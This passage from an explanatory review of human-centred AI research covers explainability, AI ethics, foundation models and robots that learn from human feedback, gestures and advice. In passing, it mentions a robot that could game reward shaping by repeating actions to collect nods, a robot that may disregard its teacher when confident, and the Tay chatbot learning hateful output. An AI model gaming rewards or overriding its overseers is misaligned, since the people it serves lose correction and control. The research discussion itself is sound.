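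Durán and Jongsma build on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, whether or not the believer knows why. They add that an explanation tool only raises the same problem again, because people then need grounds for trusting the tool. Buijsman thinks this regress can stop, because a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, correctly describes part of what the algorithm did. But he concedes that it explains little. If the heatmap highlights a shovel, the user still doesn't know whether the algorithm responded to its shape, its colour or some combination of features.

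Krishnan argues that other tools can achieve most of what people expect from explanations. To find discrimination, for instance, one can examine the training data and compare outcomes between groups. Buijsman largely accepts this for fairness, but not for individual decisions. Software can flag a patient as unlike those in the training data, but the flag doesn't show whether the algorithm's decision about that patient was sensible. Similarly, if a doctor and an algorithm reach different diagnoses from the same symptoms, a list of the symptoms won't settle who is right. Two doctors who disagreed would ask each other for their reasons.

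This last reply is Buijsman's best, but it depends on people making good use of the reasons they get. He says that whether people catch more mistakes with explanations is partly an empirical question, and that he has not given a positive argument for requiring them. The evidence so far is discouraging, since explanations made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Buijsman could answer that the tools in those experiments did not really explain anything, since he thinks current tools fall short of what philosophers mean by an explanation. He has since returned to the question in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026).

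### What would count as an explanation

The second half of Buijsman's chapter describes what better tools should deliver. Most philosophers agree that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The philosopher Peter Lipton asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said he was full. That explained why he hadn't eaten it, but not why he hadn't left it on his plate. Current AI tools fail in the same way because they don't let users specify which alternative they have in mind. For example, someone may want to know why the bank refused their loan application rather than offering a smaller sum.

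Philosophers disagree about what a good answer contains. For James Woodward, it contains a general rule linking an input X to an output Y. Suppose X had the value x and the output was y. The rule G explains this if it meets two conditions:

- G gives y when someone sets X to x.
- For at least one other value x′, G correctly gives a different output y′.

"Setting" X means changing it without disturbing anything else that affects Y. Suppose the applicant learns from the bank's software that €3,000 more income would have secured the loan. AI researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and it covers a single alternative. The applicant could answer many more questions with a rule for how approval depends on income across the whole range, and on Woodward's account, explanations that answer more questions are better.

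Philip Kitcher looks instead for the pattern of reasoning from which the most facts follow, as Newton's laws cover both falling objects and planets. Carl Craver and David Kaplan want a model of the mechanism, meaning the relevant parts and how they interact. A neural network can have a trillion parameters, and listing them would not help anyone understand it. Buijsman therefore suggests describing the mechanism at a higher level, by the training data, the number of layers and the training settings. Developers could then build tools that show how an output would change if the training data were different, though he knew of no such tools when he wrote the chapter.

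Such tools would help developers more than loan applicants. All three accounts come from the philosophy of science, where the aim is to understand why something happened. The first half of the chapter, however, argues that people need explanations to judge whether a decision rested on good reasons. Woodward's rule might show exactly how a postcode lowers an applicant's chances without settling whether a bank should use postcodes. To challenge the decision, the applicant needs a standard of fairness as well as an explanation.

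### Slavkovik on ethical principles

The part on ethics and law covers standards of this kind. It includes the chapter "Mythical Ethical Principles for AI and How to Attain Them" by Marija Slavkovik, an AI researcher at the University of Bergen. Six months before the school, Slavkovik (2021), in *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics*, described AI as a mirror of society. Slavkovik warned that people who discuss AI ethics easily slip into discussing "how to fix what is wrong with humanity" when they should be trying to understand the mirror. This advice is useful to developers, who can't wait for society to become fair before they check a loan model for bias. But the comparison has limits, since the jammed side streets of the 2019 report, for instance, did not reflect anything the drivers wanted.

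Slavkovik also proposed research groups that span university faculties and are open to policy makers. The ACAI book partly does this by putting computer scientists and lawyers in the same part. Slavkovik's later work has moved towards things that people can measure or use. The University of Bergen's *Marija Slavkovik* lists a 2025 procedure for measuring fairness when software predicts a quantity, such as a price, and a paper from the same year on contesting the decisions of black-box AI.

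### A handbook for foundation models

Chetouani is also editing an open-access *Handbook of Human-AI Collaboration* with Lukowicz and Nowak, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2018 definition. It does not seem to have appeared yet. A bookseller's listing gives no publication date, and Lukowicz's biography is still marked "under preparation".

The handbook is about foundation models, large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Transformers took up three of the 21 chapters in the 2023 book, while seven of the handbook's eight sections are about the models built on them, which the editors also call "Large Whatever Models". The handbook covers explanation, argumentation, ethics and law again, but now as they apply to this one technology. That makes it more relevant to the AI people use, though it could also date quickly, as Steels's example of BERT did.

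The change of subject also makes it harder to build in values "by design". The 2019 method starts before a product exists, but a hospital that builds an assistant on a foundation model starts after another company has chosen the training data and shaped how the model behaves. The hospital can still write instructions, set limits and test the result. Testing therefore matters more, and the editors plan to cover evaluation benchmarks and datasets.

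They also plan to cover "co-adaptation", in which people and models change each other over time, including how people think, feel and behave. If months of conversation with a model change what its users want, their satisfaction at the end is poor evidence that its responses matched their original values.

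## Chetouani's research: robots that people can teach and that offer help

In his own chapter of the ACAI book, Chetouani reviewed how people teach robots tasks. This matters for human-centered AI because a robot in someone's kitchen will encounter objects and habits its makers did not foresee, and the person who lives there is rarely a programmer. Being able to teach the robot also gives that person some say in how it behaves. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) had already surveyed methods for teaching robots that learn by trial and reward. Anis Najar wrote the survey under Chetouani's supervision.

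### Trial and error, with a teacher

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In one common method, Q-learning, the robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it updates the estimate:

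Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any action in the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward at the end of a task slowly raises the estimates for the steps that led to it. Learning this way takes many attempts, some of them dangerous, and it is hard to write a reward function that covers everything people care about. A teacher can help with these problems by giving the robot teaching signals, mainly feedback, demonstrations and instructions.

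People can give a robot feedback on how good its last action was, for example by nodding or shaking their head. This is easy to do, but a shake of the head doesn't show the robot what it should have done instead. When people can only give feedback, they also use it to hint at what the robot should do next. A robot that interprets such a hint as a rating of its last action learns the wrong thing. According to Najar and Chetouani's survey, robots learned significantly better once teachers had a separate way to give guidance.

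A demonstration gives the robot a whole sequence of situations and actions. The teacher might move its arm by hand or steer it with a joystick. This suits movements that are too fast to describe as they happen. But the teacher has to be able to do the task or control the robot's joints, and people with limited mobility, who may need a household robot most, may be unable to do either.

An instruction names the action to take, such as "turn left". The teacher only has to communicate it, but the robot has to interpret the words or gestures and work out when the instruction applies. If someone tells it to turn left at a red chair, the instruction might apply to every chair or to everything red. A written rule can state the condition exactly, but its author has to know what the robot's sensors can detect.

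### From a nod to a changed policy

Suppose a robot is sorting objects and its teacher wants it to use its left hand. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four ways in which the teacher's advice can enter the learning process:

- **Reward shaping:** the robot counts a nod as extra reward. Through γ, the nod also raises the estimates for earlier steps.
- **Value shaping:** the nod directly raises the estimate Q for using the left hand in that situation.
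- **Policy shaping:** the nod makes the robot more likely to choose the left hand, but leaves its rewards and value estimates alone.
- **Decision biasing:** the robot uses its left hand because the teacher told it to, and learns only from what happens next.

With reward shaping, if a nod adds enough reward, the robot may do best by putting the object down and picking it up again to get another nod. Value shaping has a subtler problem, because Q also reflects how close the robot is to its goal, which a nod doesn't indicate. Policy shaping has performed better overall in the studies the survey covers.

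In the version of policy shaping that Shane Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, the robot treats the teacher as a fallible witness. Suppose the teacher labels an action correctly with probability C, and the action has received D more positive than negative labels. If the robot had no view beforehand, the probability that the action is right is:

P = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Each positive label multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each negative label divides them by the same amount, so only the difference D matters. With a teacher who is right 80% of the time, one positive label multiplies the odds by 4, so two make them 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. With a teacher who is right 60% of the time, two positive labels make the odds only 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

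The robot then multiplies these probabilities by those of its own policy and rescales the result. Suppose exactly one hand is right, and experience has led the robot to give the left hand a probability of 0.3. Two nods for the left hand from the better teacher raise this to 0.87, so the robot changes hands. Two nods from the weaker teacher raise it only to 0.49, which leaves the robot undecided.

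The formula assumes that teachers make mistakes equally often in both directions, but a teacher who likes to encourage learners praises wrong actions more often than they reject right ones. Such a teacher might praise 90% of right actions but also 50% of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions are equally common, 70% of this teacher's labels are correct. After two nods, the formula with C = 0.7 gives a probability of 0.84 that the action was right, but the true probability is 0.76. The error is larger after one nod and one shake of the head. In the formula, the two cancel out and give 0.5, but the true probability is 0.26, because this teacher seldom shakes their head, which makes a shake stronger evidence than a nod.

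A robot could avoid this by learning each person's habits, which was the aim of Khamassi's micro-project at ISIR. But the formula also treats every label as independent evidence, so when a teacher misunderstands the task and keeps making the same mistake, the robot becomes more certain of that mistake each time.

### Working out what a gesture means

Before a robot can follow instructions given as gestures, a programmer normally has to define what each gesture means. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (2020), Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani had the robot work out the meanings while it learned the task. At first, the robot can tell only that a gesture is some kind of instruction. As it learns from feedback or rewards which action works in a situation, it adjusts the meaning of the gesture it saw there by the same amount. It can then use that meaning to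 guess what to do when it sees the gesture in another situation.

Gestures greatly reduce how much the robot has to learn. Without them, it has to learn a value for each of nine actions in each of 864 situations, or 7,776 values. With one gesture per action, it has to learn only what the nine gestures mean (81 values) and which gesture belongs to each situation (864 links), a total of 945.

The researchers first tested the method in simulation on sorting objects and finding the way through a maze, with a teacher who made no mistakes. They ran 1,000 training sessions for each set-up. The table shows the number of steps within which 99% of sessions succeeded, and the largest number of teaching signals that any session needed.

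| Task | Steps: feedback only | Steps: with gestures | Signals: feedback only | Signals: with gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 503 | 103 | 563 | 159 |
| Maze | 393 | 39 | 568 | 227 |

The method coped with some wrong instructions, but when half of them were wrong, the sorting robot needed 1,011 steps, twice as many as with no instructions. In the maze, the method had another weakness when the robot learned from a programmed reward instead of feedback. Some positions had two equally good moves, so the robot could learn one while the teacher was pointing towards the other, and then misread the gesture. Instructions given in only half the positions slowed learning from about 25,000 steps to 67,000. Adding feedback solved the problem because the teacher could correct the misreading.

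Najar and colleagues then ran 16 sessions with a real Baxter robot, which sorted objects on a table while a camera tracked the teacher's head and hands. In the harder version of the task, gestures cut the average session from 67 minutes to 31 and the number of teaching signals from 466 to 215. They also cut the number of steps the robot spent in unwanted situations, such as holding an object in the wrong hand, from 70 to 10. But the only teacher was Najar, who had helped design the system, and a screen on the robot's head showed which gesture it had linked to the current situation. So the method worked on a physical robot with an expert teacher, but the sessions didn't test how a newcomer would manage. A newcomer would also have limited freedom in choosing signals, since the robot recognised only a fixed set of gestures, and nodding and shaking the head had fixed meanings.

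In the simulated version, the robot follows a gesture only if it is more confident about the gesture's meaning than about its own policy. This protects it from misread gestures, but also lets it disregard its teacher. The 2019 concept report required that people keep final control, so such a robot would also need a stop command that it obeys regardless of its own estimates.

### When the robot speaks first

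Chetouani has also studied how robots can help people, in his micro-project on robots that offer information unasked. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) appears to be the project's published result, since it covers the same subject and its four authors, including Chetouani, come from the project's three organisations.

Their robot has a list of goals that a person at home might have: hiking, going for a walk, watching television or reading. It calculates the shortest plan for each goal from the current situation and assumes the person wants the goal with the fewest steps left. Hiking takes four steps: collecting a backpack, a compass and a water bottle, then going outside. Once the person has picked up the backpack, hiking has three steps left and the other goals still have four, so the robot fetches the water bottle. If the person starts with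 the water bottle, which is also on the television list, two goals tie and this part of the system proposes nothing. The robot can't go outside for the person, so when everything is packed it tells them they are ready to leave.

Another part of the system looks for trouble ahead, such as hail. It gives every situation a desirability from 0 to 1 and predicts what will happen if the robot does nothing. For a problem that already exists, the case for acting is:

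opportunity = min(1 − desirability now, desirability after acting)

Because the formula takes the smaller number, the score is high only if the present situation is bad and the action would make it good. For a future problem, such as hail two steps ahead, the robot can use the worst situation it predicts instead of the present one.

The robot then has to choose between fetching the compass and warning about the hail. To compare the two, the system rates a situation lower while the person's intention is unfulfilled, and rates the result of helping higher. In the paper's example, the rating of the present situation drops from 0.7 to 0.1 and that of the result rises from 0.3 to 0.9. This raises the score for fetching the compass from 0.3 to 0.9, so the robot would do that before giving a hail warning that scored 0.8.

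The programmers set these figures, which are value judgements. Buyukgoz and colleagues took the desirability of each situation as given, adjusted it by fixed amounts and left better methods to later research. They also assumed that people act rationally and that the robot sees everything they do. They tested the system in a single simulated household, as an illustration. Under the micro-project's plan, published by ISIR, the robot would also consider what the person already knows. That would matter a great deal for a robot that talks, since a hiker who has just read the forecast doesn't need to hear it again. The published system records that the robot has given a warning, but it has no fuller model of what the person knows.

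In an earlier pilot study, *Exploring Behavioral Creativity of a Proactive Robot* (2021), Buyukgoz, Pandey and colleagues, again including Chetouani, tested a robot's unrequested advice on real people choosing ingredients for a dish. In half of the study, the researchers assigned a recipe, and the robot told participants to remove ingredients that didn't belong. In the other half, participants could make up their own dish, but the robot still guessed their intention from the seven recipes it knew, so its advice might steer them away from an original idea towards one of those recipes. The researchers found signs of a relationship between proactivity, creativity and success at the task, but thought it too early to recommend how such a robot should behave.

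### Teachers who are not oracles

The gesture experiment is now partly outdated because language models have made it much easier for robots to interpret ordinary speech. A robot can combine a model's estimate of which skill fits a request with an estimate of whether that skill will work. It no longer has to learn by trial and error what "turn left" means, although it would still have trouble with gestures particular to one person.

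Baraka, Idrees, Chetouani and 16 others warned in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) that enthusiasm for large models and datasets was crowding out research on robots that learn during an interaction. They define the field by a loop in which the person influences what the robot does, the robot influences what the person teaches, and the robot gets better at its task as a result. This definition excludes robots that learn alone from recorded demonstrations.

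They point out that language models train on trillions of examples, and that a robot recording 30 frames a second would need over 1,000 years to collect that many. A thousand robots could do it in about a year, so this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Their better argument is that no dataset collected in advance can contain a particular household's preferences, so a robot that knows how to cook still has to find out how the family likes its food.

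Baraka and colleagues also ask researchers to "treat humans as humans, not oracles". In this field, an oracle is a simulated teacher that always gives the right answer, like the one in the maze experiment. Human teachers get tired, change their minds and adapt to the robot.

In *Teaching is a Process*, published in August 2026, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens looked at what people would do if the robot's design did not limit them. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a floor without breaking vases, and the other pushed medication across a table. After each of the six videos, participants wrote how they would help the robot, which gave 204 answers.

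Many answers could not be conveyed to a robot that accepts only nods and shakes of the head. Some participants wanted to coach the robot step by step. Others wanted to redesign it, for instance with a better gripper, or to make the task easier by removing some of the vases. Some would have given it a map, which assumes that the robot can use facts as well as commands. Some would deliberately have done nothing, to let it learn by itself.

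People also judged the robots by different standards, sometimes comparing an action with what the task required and sometimes with the robot's earlier attempts. This creates another difficulty for policy shaping, because a teacher may praise a clumsy push for being better than the last one, but the formula counts the praise as evidence that the push was right.

Hilpert and colleagues call the study exploratory. Participants never taught a robot, 26 of the 34 were men, and one researcher did the main coding of the answers, though colleagues reviewed the results. The study is still useful evidence against designing robots around a teacher who only says "good" or "bad".

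### Whose values the robot learns

Teachable robots have an advantage over the "by design" method of the 2019 concept report. Designers don't have to predict every preference, because people can correct the robot after it arrives. This helps with the Collingridge dilemma, since people can still change the system to some extent once they know what it does.

With the methods in this section, a robot learns what its teacher approves of, but it has no way to check whether the teacher should approve of it. Baraka and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was producing hateful messages within 16 hours. They want robots to check what people teach them against fixed safety limits. They also point out that it is hard to say who is accountable when a robot learns something harmful, because both its engineers and its teacher shape its behaviour.

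When teachers disagree, the policy-shaping formula favors whoever gives more feedback. Suppose one person in a household nods when the robot tidies a child's desk, and another shakes their head. The labels cancel out and the formula gives 0.5, the same as if nobody had given feedback. If the first person nods five times and the second objects twice, then D = 3, and at C = 0.8 the formula gives a 98% probability that tidying is right. The formula cannot represent a disagreement about values, because it is based on the assumption that there is one right answer and that anyone who departs from it has made a mistake.

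Baraka and colleagues recognise that teachers may disagree, and suggest that a household robot could learn whom to ask, such as the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car. That works when one person knows more than the others, but it doesn't help with the desk, where the child may have the best claim to decide and may never have given the robot any feedback.

Their example of a physiotherapy robot comes closer to an answer. The therapist prescribes the exercises, and the patient can have the robot adapt them, for instance when a movement hurts. Each has authority over a different part of the robot's behaviour, regardless of who gives more feedback. But somebody has to decide on that division before the teaching starts, and the robot cannot learn it by counting how often each person approves.
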